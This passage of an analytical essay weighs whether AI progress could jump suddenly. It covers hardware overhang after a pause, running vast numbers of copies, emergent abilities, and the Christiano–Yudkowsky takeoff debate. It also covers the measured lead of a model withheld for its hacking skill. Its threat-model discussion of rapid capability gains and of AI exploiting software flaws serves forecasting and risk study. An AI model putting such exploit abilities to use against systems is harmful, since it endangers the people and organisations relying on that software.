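If the world's stock of AI compute is tripling every year, it grows by about 10% in a typical month. If a new chip were ten times as good and all factories switched to it at once, the stock would nearly double in the first month, instead of taking seven or eight months to double. If the switch took three years, growth would accelerate sharply but without a sudden jump. The new chip would multiply the annual growth factor by about 10^(1/3) ≈ 2.2, so the stock would grow between six- and sevenfold a year instead of threefold.

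Past changes to AI chips suggest that a new kind of chip would spread slowly. AI chips have become faster partly by storing numbers in fewer bits, and Epoch AI found that each new number format took three to four years to come into wide use. A new kind of chip would be a bigger change, because it would also need new software and perhaps new factories.

### Clusters that arrive in large steps

A new data centre can add a lot of compute in one place on the day it opens. The record for the largest site doubles about every seven months, so a site with four times the capacity of the previous record would bring about 14 months of growth at once, though the jumps so far have been smaller. Construction also gives some warning. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* describes a database of 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, so a site large enough to break the trend would be hard to hide.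 Its chips would also have to come from the same world supply as every other site's.

### A pause in training

If governments forbid larger training runs for several years while chipmakers carry on as before, developers can use all the accumulated hardware when the ban ends, and capability might jump. People often use this possibility as an argument against a pause.

Nora Belrose argues in the 2023 essay *AI pause will likely backfire* that a pause in AI development could lead to a jump in usable compute when it ends. Most proposals for a pause leave out hardware research, which is harder to stop because graphics chips have many other uses. If their performance per dollar keeps doubling every 2.5 years, it rises 16-fold during a ten-year pause and 256-fold during a twenty-year one. Lifting the restrictions gradually would make the jump smaller, but the hardware that developers could legally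 use would still improve faster than it would have without a pause. Belrose also expects politics to make a carefully planned ending unlikely.

Training compute has been growing about fivefold a year, so a 16-fold jump after a ten-year wait would equal less than two years of growth at that rate. To return to its old trend, AI would need larger budgets and better algorithms as well as cheaper chips.

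A commenter on the essay *Against "argument from overhang risk"* imagines a three-year pause on only the largest training runs. In this scenario, hardware becomes 64 times as good, algorithms improve by the same factor, and companies become willing to spend eight times as much, so the next run uses about 33,000 times as much effective compute. The hardware figure looks far too high, since hardware that improves 49% a year becomes only 3.3 times as good in three years. But even a 33,000-fold increase equals just over three years of growth if effective compute grows 27-fold a year.

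So the commenter's large number amounts to an almost exact return to the old trend. In general, if progress catches up completely after a pause of n years, n years of progress arrive at once. This would not be a discontinuity by AI Impacts' definition, because progress never rises above the earlier trend. People who had spent the pause with the old systems would still face a sudden change, which is what Belrose fears.

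### How much catching up to expect

Zach Stein-Perlman, in AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, says that developers would catch up rapidly after a pause only if the restriction ended suddenly or they evaded it, and if they could then return to where they would have been. At one extreme, they would return to the old trend immediately, and at the other, progress would resume at its old rate, with everything delayed by the pause. Stein-Perlman expects something in between, partly because developers learn from each training run. A 10^28 FLOP run would go better if the same company had completed a 10^27 FLOP run a year earlier. AI progress also brings in revenue, attracts researchers and supplies research tools, and a pause would weaken all of these.

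We can calculate an intermediate case with the model in Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). Compute doubles every six months, even during a pause. Suppose that quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of research, and that a takeoff would last 18 months without a pause. If the laboratory pauses for a year at the start of the takeoff, it resumes with four times as much compute and works twice as fast. Gan's equations then imply that the takeoff lasts about 11 months after work resumes. The pause delays the final system by only about five months and leaves about seven fewer months to study the systems that precede it. After a two-year pause, the takeoff lasts six and a half months.

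Progress in this example is compressed into less time but never jumps. The laboratory also doesn't have to use all its extra compute to go faster. Gan shows that if the laboratory starts a year late, it can follow the original schedule with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and use the rest for safety research.

In the model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the same accumulation of chips means that the longer rivals observe an agreement to pause, the less time there is to respond to a violation. A follower initially needs 12 months to catch up with the leader, but only 5.7 months after both have paused for 24 months.

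### Would chips keep accumulating?

These calculations assume that a pause doesn't affect the supply of hardware. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* argues that a pause would reduce demand for chips, and with it investment in factories, hardware research and the people and tools needed for large training runs. Some of that work has to happen in sequence, so developers might need almost as long to use up the overhang as they would have needed without a pause.

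Commenters replied that chipmakers would still have other customers, since people would buy graphics chips for games and companies would need chips to run existing models. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) strengthens this reply. Its rough indicators suggest that the use of AI models, measured in tokens, is growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to run them grows 3.4-fold. If a pause covered only large training runs, demand for chips could stay high for years. Under a ban on all AI development, demand would eventually fall as the market ran out of new uses for old models.

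History offers little support for expecting progress to catch up after a pause. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* reviewed several hundred graphs of technological progress, looking for a pause with an outside cause followed by rapid catch-up. The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 when the Second World War diverted industry to other work, but engines kept improving. In 1963 a car became the first with a jet engine to break the record, and speeds rose very rapidly for two years. They didn't quite reach the old trend before progress stopped again.

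A pause in AI development could slow chip development, because AI is a major market for graphics chips and the only one for Google's TPUs. A lull in attempts at the land speed record had no such effect on jet engines, since fast cars made up almost none of the market for them. AI Impacts adds that governments seldom lift a temporary ban completely. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences halted experiments with recombinant DNA, and strict guidelines replaced the halt after a conference the next year. Investors and researchers may also leave a field that governments have shut down.

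Readers raised two objections. The first was the case of the US navy between the world wars. Someone replying on LessWrong agreed that it might be a partial case but attributed it to different causes. The second, in a comment to AI Impacts, was that most technologies depend on research into the technology itself, whereas AI may depend mainly on compute, which keeps getting cheaper anyway. This second objection is a good reason not to rely too heavily on the historical record. It is also Ngo's first premise, so anyone convinced that compute drives AI should take overhang after a pause more seriously than the record alone would justify.

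### Many copies at once

A hardware overhang can matter even if training compute never jumps, because it concerns the compute available to run AI systems. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) defines it as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when someone develops the software. If the first human-level system needs only a tiny fraction of the world's chips to run, its owners can soon run a great many copies.

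Today's methods make this likely, because training a model takes far more computation than running one copy. Training takes about 6ND operations for a model with N parameters and D tokens of text. Producing one token takes about 2N operations, a multiplication and an addition for each parameter. The chips that trained the model could therefore produce 3D tokens in the time training took. If they trained it on 15 trillion tokens in 100 days, they could produce about 5.2 million tokens a second. That is enough to run about 150,000 copies at 35 tokens a second each.

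Memory limits would reduce this number, while heavy use of reinforcement learning would increase it, because the developer would need a larger cluster for the same text. devrandom (2024), in *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, expects the hardware that trains the first AGI to be able to run millions of copies. Todd estimates that the world's existing chips could do the work of about 100 million people with GPT-5's abilities.

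AI Impacts doubts that copying would cause a discontinuity. Any software can spread to millions of machines, but it usually replaces something slightly worse that was already running on them, as when a new audio player replaces an older one. On this view, copying can only amplify a jump in capability that has some other cause.

That answer works well if each system is only a little more useful than the last, but less well if there is a threshold. Suppose one model makes too many mistakes to do a job without supervision and its successor doesn't. The number of AI workers who can do that job alone could go from zero to millions in weeks, even though training compute and average test scores had followed their usual trends. Competition for chips would slow the spread somewhat, but Todd says an H100 rents for about $2 an hour and can run about ten GPT-5-level workers, so the price could rise a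 long way before human workers became cheaper.

Some people, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, have argued that developers should advance AI as fast as possible so that the smartest systems would always need most of the world's hardware. If Anyone Builds It's *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?* rejects this argument because a system that at first needs much of the world's compute might soon find algorithms that need far less. It adds that Altman went on to build much more hardware, which would increase the overhang he had warned about.

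### Power, chips and memory

Electricity is already a constraint. Tunguz's *What if we run out of capacity* reports that in late 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company might have chips in its inventory that it couldn't plug in. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI supercomputers* projects that if past trends continued, the largest system of 2030 would need 9 gigawatts and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Nine gigawatts is nearly five times the capacity of all OpenAI's data centres at the end of 2025.

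Memory, which often limits how fast chips can run a model, is scarce as well. Alderson reports in *Is the AI compute crunch here* that the price of one common type of computer memory rose from $110 to $415 between May and December 2025. He expects the shortage to last until new factories begin large-scale production in 2028. Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, also expected no relief before then.

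It is less clear how soon the capacity to run models will fall short. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's newest chips could produce 20 billion tokens a second from a large open model if requests were short, but only 500 million if they were very long. Requests are often very long when AI works as an agent. Epoch's estimates of demand range from 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second. With short requests, capacity would be five times the highest of these estimates, but that surplus would disappear in about 18 months if use grew tenfold a year and capacity 3.4-fold. With very long requests, demand may already exceed capacity. These figures are rough because they treat tokens from small and large models alike.

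Such a shortage can slow training even while the stock of chips grows, because developers have to choose between training new models and serving paying customers.

### Capital

Money may become the tightest limit. OpenAI expects its data centres to reach a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 at the end of the year, its capacity will have grown 2.5-fold a year since 2025, compared with threefold before that. Once the leading developers use most of the world's AI chips, their compute can grow only as fast as total chip production. Epoch AI calculates that fourfold annual growth would then require spending on AI infrastructure to more than double every year. Spending would rise from $1 trillion in 2027 to more than $8 trillion in 2030, about 8% of the world's present output. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI made the economy grow much faster.

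If spending on chips stopped growing, growth in compute would slow gradually. Suppose the stock of computing power has just tripled to 100 units, 67 of them bought in the last year. If spending stays flat and each dollar buys 30% more computing power every year, the next three years add 87, 113 and 147 units. If no chips wear out, the stock grows 1.9-fold, then 1.6-fold, then 1.5-fold. Epoch AI therefore expects no "wall" if growth in frontier compute slows around 2029.

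### Export controls

Export controls can hold back one country while the world total keeps growing. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has only about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If capacity doubles every seven months, Huawei's data centre is a little over two years behind. If China suddenly gained unrestricted access to the best chips, its developers could close some of that gap quickly, though they would still have to buy and install the chips.

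Restrictions on chips also don't stop progress in algorithms. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, a strong Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. Its final training run took 2.8 million hours of chip time on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia weakened to comply with US rules. Ten thousand such chips could finish the run in 12 days.

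### Why a stall would not support a sudden leap

A lasting shortage would break the exponential trend and make many forecasts wrong. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, slower compute growth delays AI that can do month-long tasks from 2029 to 2033. But Ngo's conclusion requires only that progress have no sudden leaps, and compute that grows slowly or not at all still changes continuously. If compute drives capability, a stall should make capability rise more slowly too.

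A stall could end abruptly, however, if one shortage let other resources pile up. Chips waiting for electricity are the clearest example. At the end of 2025, perhaps 4 to 8 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold were not yet running. Switching them all on in one day would have raised the world's working AI compute by 25–67%, equal to about two and a half to five and a half months of growth. A ten-year jump would need a far larger backlog, and companies have little reason to spend years buying chips they can't use.

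Developers short of compute would also have more reason to look for better algorithms. If they found a very good one, they could apply it immediately to all their existing chips. Capability might then jump without any growth in compute, which would count against the premise that algorithms and other inputs don't jump.

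## Whether smooth compute gives smooth capability

Even if compute and algorithms both improve steadily, so that effective compute never jumps, Ngo's conclusion still depends on an unstated third premise, that capability responds smoothly to compute. Scaling laws show a smooth response for pretraining loss, which averages over a vast number of small predictions. A model's ability to finish a piece of work, which is what users care about, can change much faster than that average.

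### Long tasks and small errors

If a task has 50 steps and a single mistake ruins the result, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time, with independent errors, completes it with probability 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. Raising the model's accuracy by nine percentage points, to 99% per step, raises that probability to about 60%, more than a hundred times as high.

How sudden this looks depends on how quickly the steps improve. Mertens and colleagues found that ten times the compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer on a broad test by about 2.2. For illustration, the table assumes the same increase in the odds of getting each step right.

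| Training compute | Success per step | Success on 10 steps | Success on 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 10 times as much | 95.2% | 61% | 9% |
| 100 times as much | 97.8% | 80% | 32% |
| 1,000 times as much | 99.0% | 90% | 60% |

The full rise takes a thousandfold increase in training compute, or a little over four years if compute grows fivefold a year. If better algorithms raise the growth of effective compute to 27-fold a year, it takes about two years. That is a short time for an ability to go from useless to useful, but it spans several generations of models, and anyone who had tested them on ten-step tasks would have expected the rise.

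Mistakes do less damage in real tasks, because a model can notice and repair them. But a model that learns to check its own work may improve at every step at once, which is another way the success rate on long tasks could rise suddenly, within a single generation of models.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not predict such an ability. In their examples, GPT-3 models scored close to zero on simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers, until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, then improved sharply. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, models with up to about 10^22 FLOP did no better than guessing, while those with 3 to 5 × 10^23 FLOP did much better.

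The gap between those last two groups is at least 30-fold, which takes about two years to cross at fivefold annual growth. Part of the apparent suddenness comes from testing only a few widely spaced model sizes.

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) attributed most of the other apparent jumps in ability to scoring. Many tests give credit only for a perfect answer. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, it gets a five-digit answer right with probability p^5, which stays near zero for a long time as p rises and then climbs steeply. When they gave GPT-3 models partial credit for nearly correct sums, the scores rose smoothly. They also found that more than 92% of the supposed emergent abilities in a large collection of tests appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring methods. Similarly harsh scoring rules also let them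 make ordinary image networks appear to gain abilities suddenly.

Wei and colleagues had anticipated this explanation and thought it incomplete, because they also saw jumps on tasks where a model only has to choose between categories. Du, Zeng and colleagues later supported this view in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), finding that performance on some tasks stayed at chance until pretraining loss fell below a certain level, even under smoother scoring.

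Even where Schaeffer and colleagues are right, the jump may matter in practice, because a sum with one wrong digit is useless to an accountant. Their result shows that a suitable measure can often reveal the improvement early, which helps with forecasting. But the fear of a sudden leap is about usefulness, and their result doesn't show that usefulness improves smoothly.

### Predicting task performance from compute

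If capability rose smoothly with compute, developers should be able to forecast a large model's test scores from those of smaller models. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed existing data on such forecasts and found predictable scaling in only 39% of cases. It also found that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the trend.

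Multiple-choice tests show why capability is hard to predict from loss. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the right answer from 30% to 40%. The model switches to the right answer if the probability of the most likely wrong answer rises from 35% to 38%, but still fails if it rises to 45%. Loss improves equally in both cases because it depends only on the probability of the right answer.

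In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) got a more encouraging result by fitting accuracy directly to training compute instead of going through loss. They kept the ratio of training text to parameters fixed and found that a simple power law described the logarithm of accuracy well on several popular tests, for models with up to 17 billion parameters. Whitfill and colleagues also found a regular relation between compute and time horizon in the Llama and Qwen families.

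These findings are compatible because broad averages and well-chosen tests tend to follow compute even though many individual tasks don't. The third premise is therefore much safer for general capability than for any particular ability. A single ability, such as breaking into computers, can be enough to cause trouble.

### Humans and chimpanzees

The best-known argument against the third premise comes from evolution. Human brains are just a few times larger than those of chimpanzees, but only humans have built cities and nuclear weapons. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares two evolutionary steps that each roughly quadrupled the number of neurons. The step from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees changed little, but the next one, to humans, changed the world. By analogy, developers might enlarge their models repeatedly with modest results, then get enormous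 results from the next enlargement.

Humans diverged from chimpanzees over about seven million years, a short time compared with the roughly 500 million years that animals have been evolving brains. If we shrink that longer history to the roughly 70 years since AI research began, seven million years becomes about one year. The post rightly calls this comparison forced, since nothing suggests that the two histories run at proportional speeds.

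Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, answered the analogy in an essay before he and Yudkowsky argued about it at length (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He argued that evolution did not select chimpanzees for science, technology or the ability to build on one another's knowledge. Selection can steadily improve the traits it favours while other traits change very abruptly as a side effect. Simple changes that would have made chimpanzees far better at technology may have gone unused because they did little for survival. AI developers select for usefulness, so they should find such changes early, while the resulting systems are still weak.

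Astral Codex Ten compares evolution to a company that keeps improving its products but forgot to set up a sales department. Once it hires salespeople, its sales jump from almost nothing to millions. A company that had cared about profit all along would never have had that jump.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, replied that evolution didn't select humans for building nuclear plants either. It selected them for things like chipping stone axes and outwitting one another, and the same mental machinery turned out to work for physics. He argued that natural selection could add only a modest number of genes in the time separating humans from their chimpanzee-like ancestors, so some fairly small change to a chimpanzee-like mind must make it capable in many fields at once, whatever evolution was selecting for. Yudkowsky granted that progress should look somewhat different when people aim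 for generality, but he objected that this doesn't mean it will be smooth.

Culture may also have its own threshold. If each learner copies a skill correctly 90% of the time, it passes through a chain of about ten people before someone gets it wrong. At 95%, the chain is about twice as long. A small improvement in learning can therefore make culture far more valuable, much as a small improvement per step greatly raises the chance of completing a 50-step task. On this view, human progress would have been abrupt even if evolution had been selecting for technology all along. But some skills are much easier to copy than others, so the number of skills a species can pass on might still grow gradually.

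The argument establishes that a modest change to a mind can eventually have vast effects, but it is much weaker evidence about how AI will come to have them. Much of human power comes from knowledge that accumulated long after our brains reached their present size, and language models absorb much of that knowledge in training. Christiano's reply is persuasive as long as developers are looking for improvements in the right place. If they overlook a simple improvement for years, as Pachocki thinks they often have, they are in much the same position as the company without a sales department.

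### Smooth curves found afterwards

Yudkowsky's broader objection is that people can nearly always find a smooth curve after the event, but a precursor with 95% of the technology can have far less than 10% of the effect. The first nuclear reactor to sustain a chain reaction had a predecessor an hour earlier that almost could. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their first successful aeroplane, but none flew 80% as well.

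He used the reactor to argue against the idea that AI must be mediocre at improving itself before it is good at it. In a chain reaction, each generation of neutrons produces the next, and the multiplication factor is the size of one generation divided by the size of the one before. With a factor of 0.999, only about one neutron in 22,000 remains after 10,000 generations. Raising the factor by about 0.2 percent, to 1.001, makes the number of neutrons grow about 22,000-fold over the same number of generations.

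The number of neutrons never jumps in this example. Just above the threshold, it takes nearly 700 generations to double. Whether anyone has time to react depends on how long a generation lasts, and a generation of AI research includes the time it takes to run experiments. Christiano expected AI's effect on research to build up continuously too. AI might double the speed of the whole field, double it again six months later, and double it again three months after that.

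Astral Codex Ten gives another version of the objection, using a hypothetical AI whose effective IQ triples every year, though nobody can measure it well. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, someone publishes a minor paper about improved test scores, but in the year it goes from 66 to 200, it transforms society. Historians could later draw a perfectly regular curve, but people at the time would not have known what a given point on it meant.

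Christiano proposed forecasting each field separately by extending the trend in what AI can do, estimating when its output will match that of people, and then asking how long it will take to become twice as useful. He thought this doubling would take about a year at the recent pace, rather than a few weeks. The change is sudden only if the first working version of a system is already very important. He thought people usually build a working version somewhat before that point, as they had with coding assistants.

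Yudkowsky asked how anyone could measure "real actual AI progress". Christiano suggested measuring the compute needed for a given task, which falls as methods improve, or the quality of the output for fixed resources. Yudkowsky thought these measures would be interesting to know but not obviously relevant to anything important.

Coding has since developed largely as Christiano expected. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's time horizon for software tasks rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Each model was clearly more useful than the last, and coding assistants did not jump from worthless to superhuman. But Yudkowsky had said in 2021 that he also expected weaker systems to write simple programs first. The coding record is therefore stronger evidence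 for Christiano's forecasting method than against Yudkowsky's fear, which concerns what happens later.

Yudkowsky is right that a trend alone doesn't show which abilities will appear when. Someone who knew in 2021 that the time horizon would reach 12 hours in early 2026 could have predicted a great deal about programming, but not when models would begin to find serious flaws in well-tested software. Christiano himself was not certain that progress would be continuous, and Astral Codex Ten reports that he gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

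### The acceleration of 2024

The best scores on ECI, the broadest record of capability, began rising nearly twice as fast around April 2024. Epoch AI also finds that METR's time horizon began growing 40% faster in October 2024. Both changes roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models.

The best score on Epoch AI's list rose from 132.3 in May 2024 to 142.3 in December, when OpenAI released o1. Between April 2024 and November 2025 it rose by about 17 points a year, which implies about 9 a year before the acceleration. At the older pace, the ten-point gain would have taken 13 months instead of seven. The first reasoning models therefore put the best score about half a year ahead of that pace, though the scores are uncertain by several points.

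Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from mathematics tests, and one built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record and checked how well they predicted the following months' scores. For the first three measures, a single straight line predicted poorly, and the best forecasts came from two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

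The WeirdML index showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and developers have not focused on training for these conditions. The index also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change would have been hard to detect.

The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. Epoch AI warns that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. Many benchmarks introduced from 2024 onwards also required the long reasoning at which the new models excelled. If these benchmarks separate strong models more sharply than older benchmarks did, steady improvement can look like acceleration.

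Several other accelerating curves predicted the scores almost as well as the two lines, so we can't tell from the data whether AI progress sped up once or is still speeding up.

Training compute doesn't obviously explain why capability began to improve faster, since the largest training runs grew at their usual rate through 2024. The pace of progress changed a lot despite this smooth growth because developers had found a better use for compute.

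### Claude Mythos Preview

A more recent test case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and gave only to selected partners because of its hacking abilities. Anthropic's earlier models had followed a line that rose about 13.6 points a year on the AECI. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line, or about five months of progress at that rate (5.8 / 13.6 ≈ 0.43 years). Claude Opus 4.7, which followed within days, was 1.0 point above the line, or less than a month of progress.

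Anthropic also compared the slope of the trend before and after a chosen model. The slope increased by a factor of between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on the model chosen. With the break at Opus 4.5, it rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, and with the break at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4. The larger factor depends on the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, so it would have been much smaller if Mythos Preview had been announced later.

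The score is uncertain because few of Anthropic's benchmarks were hard enough to test Mythos Preview properly. Anthropic considered the choice of benchmarks the largest source of uncertainty, since a different reasonable set could have made the model look more or less exceptional.

Size is one plausible explanation for the lead. Zvi's *Opus 4.7 Part 1* attributes it to the model's ability to use its extra size, and adds that Anthropic probably evaluated Mythos Preview after a longer delay than other models. We can roughly check the size explanation using Todd's guess that training compute rose fivefold, or by about a year's growth. The increase came two months after the previous model, so compute was about ten months ahead of schedule. If compute supplies 46% of progress, capability should have been about four and a half months ahead, close to the five months observed. The agreement may be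 luck, because Todd's figure is only a guess, but it is what we would expect if capability responds smoothly to compute.

Anthropic credits human research. It interviewed the people involved and concluded that AI had not significantly helped them make the advances it could identify. It gave outside reviewers more detail but did not publish the advances, so the public can't check its conclusion. The two explanations could both be true, since better methods may have made a larger model worth training.

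Anthropic also said that AI assistance had not doubled its pace. Its technical staff reported that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive on average, but the company estimated that this would less than double overall progress. Mythos Preview also could not have caused the speed-up that produced it, since the speed-up came first.

### Step or slope

Later models show whether Mythos Preview was a single step or the start of a steeper trend. If it was a single step, new models should stay about five months ahead of the old trend line or fall back to it, whereas their lead should grow if the trend is now steeper.

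At first the evidence was mixed. In July, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 had been on the old trend but that Opus 5 was above it. Opus 5 scored 162.1, close to Mythos 5's 161.3. This weakens the explanation that size alone was responsible, because the Opus models are smaller and cheaper than the Mythos models. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was above the old trend and roughly on the trend since Mythos Preview, with no sign of further acceleration.

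The blogger Zvi (thezvi) argues that the public models alone are still consistent with a single jump at Mythos followed by the old rate of progress, but that the unreleased internal models rule this out. The scores Anthropic published in December support his argument. Anthropic's best score rose by about 20 points a year from June 2024 to June 2026. Its unreleased November model scored another 16.4 points higher, a gain that would have taken about ten months at that rate but took five.

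Mythos Preview therefore looks like an early point on the steeper trend that METR studied at Anthropic, perhaps somewhat above that trend because of its size.

### A small lead with large effects

General scores understate what changed in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into an index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Most of these benchmarks test whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack.

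Seven months is a modest lead, but on some tasks the difference was very large. Opus 4.6 exploited flaws in Firefox only twice in several hundred attempts. In a later test built around similar flaws, Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could reliably identify the most promising ones and build working attacks. This is the pattern Yudkowsky warned about, in which a modest gain on a general measure of capability is enough for a dangerous ability to start working.

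Mythos Preview's effect on the world is harder to separate from the money spent on using it. Epoch AI reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed 142% more serious flaws in April than their 2025 average, and 262% more in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in usage credits to look for flaws, and earlier models were already good at finding them. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily tested piece of software, and raised four false alarms. The model's clearest advance was in exploiting flaws, and much of the increase in discoveries may have come from the extra effort put into looking for them.

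### The choice of scale

Capability has no natural unit, so whether any of these changes counts as a jump depends on the chosen scale. The ECI bases its scale on an S-shaped curve, but another curve could fit the scores about as well and give different distances between models.

Anthropic's own figures show how much the measured gap between two models can change. Its earlier reports gave scores of 161.3 for Mythos 5 and 161.98 for Mythos 5.1, a gain of 0.7 points. In December it published scores of 169.9 for Fable 5 and 174.6 for Fable 5.1, a gain of 4.7 points. Fable and Mythos models with the same number appear to be the same model with different safeguards. If so, the same improvement looks almost seven times as large on the later scale. Anthropic recalculates all its scores whenever it adds models and tests, and harder tests may have separated the strongest models more clearly.

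Measuring jumps in years removes part of this problem. If we double every score, a year's progress also doubles, so a two-year jump remains a two-year jump. But if we stretch only the top of the scale, the newest model moves further ahead of the trend from older models. The best protection against this is a long record with many tests that the strongest models still fail, and such tests are becoming scarce.

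The time horizon has the same weakness. Opus 4.6's estimated horizon of 12 hours was twice that of GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, but Lee notes that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. If the horizon normally doubles every seven months, the central estimate puts Opus 4.6 about five months ahead of schedule. The bottom of the interval puts it about four months behind, and the top puts it 22 months ahead, even if we treat GPT-5.2's estimate as exact. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate to 8 or 20 hours. Harder tasks would help, but paying one programmer to complete a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000.

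Releases also create jumps in capability, as the public sees it. A model improves gradually during training, but the public sees only the versions that a company releases. An early version of Mythos Preview was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5, and the version that partners received in April was much better. If a company's best model improves by 13.6 points a year and it releases one every six months, each release will be a step of 6.8 points, larger than the lead that made Mythos Preview famous. If a company withheld its models for two years and then released its best one, the public would see two years of progress at once, even if the company's researchers had seen steady improvement.
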